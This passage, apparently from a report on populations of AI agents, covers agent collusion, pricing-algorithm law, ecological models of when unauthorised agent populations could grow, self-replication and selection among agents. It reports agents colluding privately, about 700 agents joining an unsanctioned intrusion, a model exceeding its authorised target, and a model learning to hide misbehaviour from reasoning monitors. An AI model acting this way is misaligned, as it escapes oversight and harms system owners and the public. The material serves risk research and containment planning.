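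A language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5, and a formula compared how well the pair and the other agents had done relative to their best available choices. The private channel clearly raised the message score, by about half a point on average. It did not reliably improve the pair's results, with an average gain of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The researchers call planning that leads to no collusive action "collusion on paper".

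Some of that paper collusion may just be teamwork. In one example that Nakamura and colleagues give from the private channel, an agent says which task it is taking, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A colleague might say the same in an open meeting. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

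One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did benefit measurably from a private channel when tested with 50 pairs of runs instead of 10, but the researchers had picked it because it looked suspicious in the first round, which makes a positive result more likely. When they told pairs of agents to maximise their own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage over the rest of the team, compared with 11 without such instructions. Reading the private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

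The success of collusion depended heavily on how much power the colluding agents had. In a simulated group of hospitals, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of agents from ordinary departments often failed. An operator with limited time to monitor agents would benefit from starting with those that control something the others need.

### Few sellers so far

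None of these studies tests a market with many sellers. Calvano and colleagues used at most four, Fish and colleagues used two, Anthropic used eight, and the Arena games with a published line-up had three. The German data cover thousands of stations, but the most informative comparisons are between places with one, two or three. The prediction that a hundred independent sellers would find collusion difficult is therefore untested for AI agents, as is the suggestion that shared models would make it easier. Both would be easy to test, since laboratories already run groups of far more than a hundred agents.

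Large groups of agents can cooperate against people's wishes even when prices are not involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face that no human had directed.

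### Laws that look for an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. European Union law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Both apply only when there is some contact or understanding between firms. A firm that watches its rivals and independently matches their prices breaks neither law, even if everyone ends up charging too much. This makes sense because a court can order firms to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a shop to ignore its rivals' prices or tell it what to charge.

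Pricing software poses no legal difficulty when people have made the agreement to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on the plan and then used pricing programs to carry it out.

Agents that agree on a price floor in a private channel are a harder case. Their messages are excellent evidence, but their operators may never have seen them. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem in its 2016 Eturas ruling. The administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that judges could presume an agency had joined the collusion if it knew of the message and did not object, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agency knew of it. An operator whose agent handles thousands of emails could truthfully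 plead ignorance of nearly all of them. It is unsettled whether an agent's knowledge counts as its operator's, for collusion or for other harms.

Agents that match prices from a public board leave no agreement to find. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should instead forbid pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing a rival for cutting its price. Investigators can test a program by rerunning it under different conditions, which they cannot do with a sales manager's decisions. Calvano and colleagues did something similar when they forced a price cut. Honest competition can look the same as collusion at first, because a competing firm also answers a price cut with one of its own. Investigators can tell the two apart only later, when colluding programs raise their prices back up together.

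### RealPage and the state laws

The main American case concerns a common supplier, RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 for basing those recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using rivals' confidential data to generate recommendations, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least twelve months old. It would also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate suit by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million.

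The case settled, so it set no precedent on when shared software amounts to an agreement. An appeals court addressed that question in August 2025, in a case about Las Vegas Strip hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that the separate licences did not restrain trade.

Two states have since gone further than federal law. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. Plaintiffs still have to allege an agreement, but they no longer have to offer facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December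 2025, applies only to housing. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that combines data from several owners.

Legislators wrote these laws with products like RealPage's in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to general-purpose agents. Two competing shops might each ask the same language model to set prices after looking at the other's website. The model could count as a common pricing algorithm under a broad reading of California's definition, though a plaintiff would still need to show an agreement. If the shops used different models and their agents learned to follow each other's price increases, the definition probably would not apply.

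## When a population of agents can grow by itself

In the experiments described so far, people decided how many agents to run. A population might also grow without anyone's permission if its members obtained computing power and used it to start more agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a model from ecology to work out when that could happen. The paper calls this a toy theory and does not claim that any existing population is close to growing this way.

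In their model, an agent belongs to the population if it is running and can help add others. A copied model file does not count until it runs, and an agent and the helpers it directs count as one member. New members might run on stolen accounts or hacked computers. They might also be existing agents that join, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Members drop out when they run out of money, lose access to a machine or are caught by defenders.

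### Agents that work alone

The model divides time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt to add members. Suppose first that the N agents work separately. Each succeeds with probability q, and a success adds k new agents on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction m of its members. The expected change is

kqN − mN = N(kq − m),

so the population grows if q is above m/k and shrinks if q is below it.

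If k = 0.5 (one new agent for every two successes) and m = 0.1, then m/k = 0.2. With q = 0.1, a thousand agents gain 50 and lose 100 per interval, and a million gain 50,000 and lose 100,000. A larger population does not help, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to its size. A laboratory that knew k and m could therefore test a single agent to learn whether a population of any size would grow.

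### The critical size

Collaboration changes this result. Suppose all N agents work together on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, every agent can use the access gained, so the population adds kN agents. The expected change in population is N(k·p(N) − m), and p can rise with N. A population too small to replace its losses might therefore grow if it were larger, even with no more capable members.

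Ecologists call this pattern an Allee effect, in which growth per member rises with population size. It is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. In the strong form, a population below a threshold size dies out and one above it grows.

To locate the threshold, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching sequences of actions. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of sequences by a roughly constant factor, so the work rises exponentially with depth. They assume that each extra step solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that N agents do N times the useful work of one. Together these assumptions give

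1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−b).

Here N_ref is a population size that someone has already tested, p_ref is the success rate at that size, and b is the gain from collaboration. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−b). The population breaks even when p(N) = m/k, which happens at

N_crit = N_ref((1 − p_ref)/(1 − m/k))^(1/b).

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, while growth requires a 20% success rate. With b = 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The last column below uses k = 0.5 and m = 0.1, as before.

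| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −2.9% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −0.8% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 22.2% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

The laboratory would correctly conclude that 16 agents cannot sustain themselves. It would be wrong to conclude the same about a thousand.

### How fragile the figure is

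The exponent 1/b is nearly 29 in this example, so small errors in the other numbers become very large ones in the result.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| b is 0.07 | 86 |
| b is 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| The 16 agents succeed 12% of the time | 244 |
| Growth requires a 25% success rate | 2,900 |
| Growth requires a 40% success rate | 1.7 million |

The last row shows that defenders would benefit from removing agents faster. Doubling the removal rate would double the required success rate from 20% to 40% and raise the critical size more than 3,000-fold.

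The available data do little to narrow down b. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working attack on a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results at five settings of how long the model reasons, and got values of b from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, the critical size would be about 1,780 at the lowest of these values and 88 at the highest. On a test of difficult web searches, b was between 0.113 and 0.328, which would give critical sizes from 45 down to 23.

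Each fit uses three data points, and many other curves would pass near them. OpenAI's published multi-agent results on security tasks only go up to 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 agents together on mathematics. Neither benchmark measures whether agents can add members to a population, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the formula is not obviously wrong.

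These low values of b may partly reflect how similar the agents are. If groups of 16 failed independently and one group's success helped everyone, two groups would both fail 81% of the time, and the critical size would be only about 34. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so adding more of them helps much less. Correlated failure makes many accidents worse, but here it would help contain the population.

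### Losses, resources and luck

The model assumes that the population loses the same fraction of its members per interval whatever its size. But a larger population is easier to notice because it uses more stolen accounts and produces more suspicious traffic. If losses were 10% per interval at 16 agents and rose by two percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, a population of 463 would lose about 13% instead of 10%. This modest change would raise the critical size from 463 to about 2.5 million.

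Growth could instead reduce a population's losses, because its members might warn one another of a search or restart agents that defenders had shut down. Whether growth raises or lowers losses probably depends on how quickly defenders share what they find.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that usable computers and accounts never become scarce, and say that k should fall as N rises if they do. Suppose that the agents can run only on a fixed stock of poorly protected machines, and that k falls in proportion to the share of it they occupy. With room for 20,000 agents, the population in the example would grow only if it had between about 570 and 4,800 members. With room for 10,000, it would not grow at any size.

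Another difficulty is that the equation describes the average across many populations, not what usually happens to one. In the example, a successful attempt leaves the population 40% larger after losses, and a failed one leaves it 10% smaller. At the critical size of 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. One success and four failures multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92, so a population of that size would usually shrink. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow a great deal. With these values of k and m, a population would need about 1,900 agents to usually grow.

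All of these corrections raise the critical size except the one for agents that protect one another. Even with these corrections, a test of a small group can give the wrong answer about a large one.

### Do larger groups achieve more?

The threshold exists only if a population's ability rises with the number of agents. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 on a closely related task, finding security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned sections of the code.

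Running on Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the difference arose because the independent agents had been told to search only the core code, and roughly half of the 266 flaws lay outside it. On the core code alone, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw, though by the rounded figures the coordinating agents did slightly better, finding about five flaws there per million tokens against three.

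Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the two methods were largely complementary. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such groups to overtake independent search. But the experiment did not vary the size of the coordinating group, so it cannot be used to estimate b. The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

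In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents, up to 1,024. The agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code or using the internet. Nobody assigned the work. Each agent announced what it would do next, checked the result and merged it into a shared version. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Across five programs, the average pass rate rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128.

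These results imply a b of about 0.056 for pandoc and 0.026 for the five programs together, close to the value in the example. But on pandoc, b was about 0.061 up to 128 agents and only 0.042 from 128 to 1,024. If the gain from collaboration keeps falling as groups grow, a formula with a constant b will underestimate the threshold. Passing more of a program's tests is also different from succeeding more often at a task that either works or fails.

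Other studies found that extra agents can make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Once a single agent could do a task more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to lower performance. Setting up a new agent on an unfamiliar machine looks more like the planning tasks, since each step depends on the last.

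Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each added member left less for the rest. But in Crawley and Tanaka's model, each new agent brings its own computing power. Kim and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence about how to divide a fixed budget than about whether a growing population becomes more capable.

Larger groups of agents are harder to coordinate, even when the budget grows. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2% on the study's measure of efficiency. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divided the information needed for a task among 2 to 100 agents, and every model did worse as the number of agents rose. The agents often gathered the right facts but failed to combine them. In Anthropic's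 game-building experiment, the share of proposed changes that agents merged fell as groups grew from 10 to 80, most steeply for the older models.

Crawley and Tanaka reworked their example for populations with such problems. If useful work rises only as N^0.72, the critical size is 1,714 instead of 463. If a shared bottleneck makes useful work level off, with a characteristic scale of 1,500 agents, the critical size is about 550, but no population grows when b is below about 0.026. If congestion makes useful work fall beyond 1,500 agents, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow. The last case assumes that agents cannot avoid the congestion, but a crowded group could split up or leave some members idle.

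### Better agents and unwilling ones

Improvements in the model may matter more than added agents. In July, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and four scored 74.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the next model, reports 85.4% for a single Astra agent and 79.1% for its predecessor. Even at the highest b that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to this test, matching one copy of the newer model would take about 180 copies of the older one. That calculation extrapolates far beyond the 16 agents tested, but it suggests why a critical size measured for one model is a poor guide to the critical size for the next. If the 16 agents in the example improved from a 10% success rate to 20%, they would be at the threshold.

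The model leaves out whether agents are willing to break into computers. If they refuse, their success rate is near zero at any population size. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents faced difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Refusals offer less protection with downloadable models, because whoever runs one can retrain it to comply.

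### Populations that depend on others

Agents need not all work on the same attempt for numbers to matter. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, models two groups that each supply something the other needs, such as login details from one and computing capacity from the other. From one generation to the next, each group's size is multiplied by

0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x),

where x is the size of the other group, in whatever unit is convenient. Without a partner, a group shrinks by a quarter each generation. If x is above 0.5, it grows.

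In Cadotte's illustrative example, two groups that each start at size 1 reach a combined size of 4.5 after five generations and 128 after fifteen. Either group alone would shrink to 0.013 after fifteen generations. If both start at 0.25 or less, both die out. Testing each group separately would never reveal the growth, however large the test, because the growth depends on the exchange between them. Nobody has measured such an exchange between real groups of agents.

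Cadotte also shows that unauthorised copies can accumulate even if every lineage eventually dies out. If each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average and a company's authorised agents leak 100 new copies per generation, about 500 unauthorised copies will be running at any time. If the number of authorised agents doubles and the leak rate per agent stays the same, there will be about 1,000. A steady leak could therefore carry a population past a critical size that no single escape would reach.

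### Agents that pay their own way

In 2024 METR described another route to growth that requires neither collaboration nor hacking into computers. Agents that no human controlled would earn money, honestly or by fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. They would spread across many machines to make it hard to shut them all down. Such agents would be self-sustaining, which the forum post *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* explains as keeping themselves running without human help, most simply by earning enough to pay for their tokens.

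This is close to the case of agents that work alone, where growth depends on each agent's own results. The cheap agent priced earlier costs about $3.30 a day. If each agent earned 10% more than that and spent everything on running agents, the population would grow by 10% a day and go from one agent to a million in about 145 days. By then the population would need to earn about $3.6 million a day, or $1.3 billion a year. Long before that, the agents would probably be competing for the same customers or victims, and their earnings would fall.

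METR's authors disagreed about how large a self-growing population of agents could become. Chip makers and cloud companies could check their buyers more carefully once they noticed the problem, so agents might support themselves for years without ever controlling 5% of the world's AI chips. A population controlling far less than that could still commit a great deal of fraud. Whether it could do worse depends on both its size and what its members can do with their resources.

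Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that models are gaining the skills needed to self-replicate. *RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models could do many parts of the task but not all of it, and that they were clearly improving. In 2026, researchers reported that models could hack into computers and replicate on their own.

### Testing larger groups before deploying them

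Crawley and Tanaka propose two precautions. The first is ecological red teaming. Red teaming ordinarily means trying to make a system misbehave, but here testers would measure how a population's success at hacking or copying itself changes with its size, how many agents each success could support, and how fast defenders would remove agents. The second is population pacing, in which a laboratory gradually raises the number of agents it deploys, stays below the estimated critical size, and repeats the estimate for every new model. They present this as a companion to Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow the growth of the models' abilities.

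The tests would be affordable but imprecise. Suppose, as in the example, that 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and 1,024 agents succeed 22% of the time. A laboratory would need about 140 attempts at each size to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each attempt lasts six hours, the tests would take about 870,000 agent-hours and cost about $120,000 with the cheapest agents or $6 million with agents at $7 an hour. The likely range for b would still be about 0.01 to 0.06, so with the other numbers held fixed, the critical size could be anywhere from about 110 to 2 million agents.

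Such tests are therefore much better at showing whether larger groups are more dangerous than at finding a safe number. A laboratory that plans to run 10,000 agents together would learn more by testing 10,000 than by extrapolating from 1,000. But a large test of hacking ability is risky. The Hugging Face intrusion began during one, so containing the agents needs at least as much care as measuring their ability.

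The other two quantities, k and m, are harder to measure in a laboratory because they depend on the outside world. The number of agents that a break-in could support depends on what other people have left unprotected, and the loss rate depends on how alert those people are. Both can change even if the model stays the same. An estimate made in a sealed environment would have to rely on guesses about both, and small errors in those guesses would greatly change the estimated critical size.

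Pacing also requires deciding which agents to count. In the model, N is the number of agents that pool their work, so a company whose customers run a million separate agents does not have a population of a million. The company could keep N small by limiting how many agents can communicate, at much less commercial cost than limiting how many it sells. This works only while the barriers between agents hold, and OpenAI's barriers failed in the Hugging Face intrusion.

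Raising the loss rate, the rate at which agents drop out, looks more promising than searching for the exact threshold. Operators can give agents spending limits and login details that expire after a few hours, and cloud companies can close stolen accounts faster. In the population model, doubling the loss rate limits the population far more than halving the number of agents deployed. A higher loss rate would also help against agents running on downloaded models, whose numbers no laboratory can control.

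## Which agents persist

Removing agents faster shrinks a population, but it may also change which agents remain, because some are harder to remove than others. This is selection, in which a population's make-up changes because some variants last longer or leave more copies than others.

### Variation, inheritance and unequal persistence

Selection requires that the members of a population differ, that they pass on some of their differences when they are copied, and that these differences affect how long they last or how many copies they leave. The members don't have to want to survive. Several parts of an agent can meet these conditions.

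| Part | How it spreads | How it changes | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A developer runs more copies or trains a successor from it | Someone retrains it | The developer retires it |
| Prompt | Users share it | A person or an agent rewrites it | Users stop using it |
| Memory file | Someone copies it to a new agent | The agent adds to it | An operator wipes it |
| Tool | Programmers install it | Someone edits the code | Programmers drop it |

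*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to whole trained models and treats the training of a single model as development, like the growth of one animal. Selection among prompts can be faster than selection among models, because anyone can copy or rewrite a prompt in seconds.

Even a small advantage in growth rate can eventually make a variant the majority. If x is the variant's share of the population and s is the amount by which its daily growth rate exceeds that of the other agents, the ratio x/(1 − x) grows by a factor of e^s each day. A variant that starts at 1% therefore reaches half the population after (ln 99)/s days. This takes about 460 days if the variant grows one percentage point a day faster (s = 0.01), and about 46 days if it grows ten points faster. These times are the same whether the total population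 is growing or shrinking.

A variant that begins as a single agent will probably die out before it spreads. If each copy leaves 1.01 successors on average, the branching process used earlier for outbreaks gives the variant about a 2% chance of lasting. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a model with a slight advantage rarely has 460 days to spread. A prompt or memory file has more time because its owner can move it to the next model.

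### Selection by people and by survival

People do most of the selecting today. Developers retire models that sell badly, and users copy whatever worked for someone else. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who copy the model and instructions of more successful peers. This kind of selection favours agents that serve the person choosing them, even though their actions can affect other people. For example, it would favour an assistant that reserves every restaurant table in town for its user, leaving none for other diners.

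When selection works by survival alone, nobody chooses which agents persist. The agents that remain are those that can pay for their computing power, or steal it, and avoid removal. Being useful helps an agent persist only if it brings in money or protection.

Even when people set the rules, selection can produce agents that nobody wanted. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. They gave the agents no feedback and did not disclose the payment rules to them or to the model that rewrote the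 prompts.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents were charged one unit for every token they wrote. The average agent there at first wrote 309 tokens to earn 100 units, and at that rate it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, agents wrote about 160 tokens each, and only 10% of their answers were right. Their prompts had come to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". No rule rewarded wrong answers, but the model needs to write out its working to get this kind of sum right.

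Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose in these too, from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the rise could be due to chance, but the rewriting may have tended to make prompts more thorough. If so, selection caused only part of the improvement in the first market.

In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. So selection can remove the variety that helps prevent correlated failure.

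### Two kinds of agent, one resource

The growth-rate example assumes that one variant's advantage never changes. In practice the advantage may shrink or reverse as agents use up servers, customers or victims. Ecologists describe such competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each kind of agent, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. K₁ and K₂ are how many of each kind the environment could support without the other. a measures how much one more agent of the second kind slows the first kind's growth, compared with one more agent of the first kind. b measures the corresponding effect of the first kind on the second.

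When the second kind has filled the environment, so that N₂ = K₂, a few arriving agents of the first kind will increase in number if aK₂ is less than K₁. Likewise, a few agents of the second kind will increase in a full population of the first if bK₁ is less than K₂.

| | bK₁ < K₂ | bK₁ > K₂ |
|---|---|---|
| aK₂ < K₁ | Both kinds persist | The first kind excludes the second |
| aK₂ > K₁ | The second kind excludes the first | One excludes the other, depending on their starting numbers |

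If the environment can support 1,000 agents of either kind alone, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, both kinds persist, with about 769 agents of the first and 385 of the second. If b rises to 1.1, the second kind dies out. If a also rises to 1.2, whichever kind has a large enough head start wins.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in these conditions, so a kind of agent that multiplies quickly while servers are idle may still lose once they are full. Two kinds that would otherwise exclude each other can both survive if they keep apart, as *Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations* (2026) finds for microbes that can move between patches. Separate marketplaces or platforms might let competing kinds of agents coexist in the same way.

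Nobody has measured these quantities for agents. An experimenter could find K₁ and K₂ by running each kind alone until its numbers levelled off. To find a and b, they could add a hundred agents of one kind, then a hundred of the other, and compare how far growth fell. They would have to repeat this with different mixtures to check that a and b are constant, as the equations assume. A new AI model could change all six numbers.

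The equations are harder to apply to competition between agents and people, because people who lose work to an agent do not disappear. N₁ would have to be hours of paid work or of attention. Attention fits better because a day has only 24 hours, whereas demand for work can grow when work becomes cheaper. Agents may also help the people they compete with, for example by finding them customers, which would lower a and could make it negative. Without values for these quantities, the equations do not predict that agents will displace people.

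### Parasites in Tierra

The best evidence of what selection for survival alone can produce in software comes from artificial life, the study of programs that copy themselves and evolve. Ordinary software is a poor starting point for evolution. The computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but did not evolve, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. When Steen Rasmussen let self-copying programs mutate, many of the results were too unstable to study.

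A year later the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with a programming language designed to tolerate mutation. Programs competed for memory and processor time, and copying sometimes introduced errors. Shorter programs took over first because they copied faster. Then parasites appeared that had lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how programs then came to exploit the parasites, defend against them, and cooperate in groups.

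Ray built in much of what parasites needed, including the ability to copy, errors and scarcity, though he didn't program any parasites himself. He also stopped programs from overwriting one another's memory but let them run one another's code, which made parasitism possible. Avida, a later system, also normally starts from a handwritten program. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) reports that almost all the self-copying programs that arose by chance in Avida could also evolve, so a designed ancestor may not be essential, although the environment was still designed.

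Language models remove one obstacle that Ray faced, because agents can vary a great deal without breaking. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment produced 1,751 rewritten prompts, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round. But Tierra let its programs copy themselves freely and gave them a place to run, while an agent that nobody supports must copy itself and run on other people's computers.

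### The case that selection favours self-serving agents

The best-known argument that selection will turn AI against people comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. Agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people would then be more likely to last.

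*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends harm. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish, and by that standard so do older labour-saving machines such as the power loom. Competition clearly favours machines that replace labour, but it favours deceptive ones only if deception is still an advantage after the victims and the developer have had a chance to respond.

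In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the virus biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They worry that current research is moving from breeder scenarios towards ecosystem scenarios.

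They also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Selecting for milk or wool doesn't make a cow or a sheep harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. But harm doesn't require great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

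Their most important claim for a population of agents is that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help agents escape that control. Suppose a population doubles every day and a daily sweep then removes half of it. At the start, one agent in 10,000 has a trait that lowers its chance of removal from 50% to 40%. Agents with the trait increase by 20% a day while the number of other agents stays level, so those with the trait make up half the population after about 50 days.

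Control can succeed without being perfect, as long as it keeps every variant shrinking. Suppose instead that the sweep removes 90% of ordinary agents and 88% of evasive ones. The evasive agents still gain share, but their number falls by 76% a day. If there were 100 of them in a population of a million, they would probably be gone within a week, and the rest would follow a few days later. A large population is more dangerous because it is more likely to include a variant that can grow faster than the sweep removes it, and a slow decline leaves more time for one to appear.

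The paper calls for "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction. Its more specific proposals, listed in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, are to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they do not favor deception.

### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. He and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, which compares current AI to domesticated animals. They argue that competition between AI companies does not favour selfishness as long as people decide which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones.

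Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as the method closest to open evolution. The system keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. The agents improve at programming, including the programming that produces their successors. But Boudry calls this breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents have descendants, and no agent reproduces outside the system.

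He gives the same answer to the objection that thousands of people now modify downloadable models as they like. Thousands of people also bred dogs, and they produced different dogs because they wanted different things. Some people who modify models will want them for spam or fraud, but that harm comes from their intentions and not from blind evolution.

Domestication protects us less than this suggests, because breeders control only what they check. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, people set all the rules, and the agents still became useless at arithmetic. Breeders may also disagree about what to keep. A market that selected only for profit would have kept Claude Opus 4.7, which earned more in the vending-machine simulation, but Anthropic wanted a more honest successor. Boudry's comparison with chess computers, which have become far stronger without becoming harder to control, also offers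 little reassurance, because a chess program can only choose moves.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare failures. This matters more as the number of agents grows. A test of 100,000 tasks would miss a one-in-a-million failure about nine times in ten, but a million agents doing one task a day would produce that failure about once a day.

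They also invoke the precautionary principle, saying society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That is a good argument for cheap safeguards, but it does not show how near the danger is. Boudry himself supports a ban on AI agents that reproduce on their own. He expects that feral agents would be hard to eliminate but that defenders would keep adapting, as they have to computer viruses for decades.

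### When helping people pays

Selection could also favour agents that help people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI lineages whose members can all fail at once because they share a model or infrastructure. After such a failure, people restore some members, favouring those that have been helpful. In this model, helpfulness slows a lineage's growth in normal times but makes it more likely to survive a shared failure.

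If restoration is all that people offer, selection favours a lineage that devotes this share of its activity to helping people:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of a member's resources that it gives up by helping. People restore a helpful member with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The quantity h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero.

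With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 0.9, a lineage that cannot restore itself spends about 28% of its activity on helping. That share falls to zero if s drops to about 0.78 or h reaches about 0.23. Agents could therefore lose the incentive to help long before they stopped needing people.

Rewards in normal times have a stronger effect. With the same c and s, selection favours members that always help if the reward adds at least 6% to what a member's resources could otherwise support. Paying customers can easily provide that much, which supports Boudry's view of the present. But customers must be able to tell which agents are helpful, and checking takes individual effort but benefits everyone. Lo and Zhao show that people who check can therefore lose out to people who don't.

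Their model also qualifies the claim about escape. Penalties that are too weak leave unhelpful behaviour profitable, while very strong ones can make it worthwhile to fake compliance or evade control. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour. The experiment trained a single model rather than selecting among agents, but the incentive is similar.

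### Software lineages and self-copying personalities

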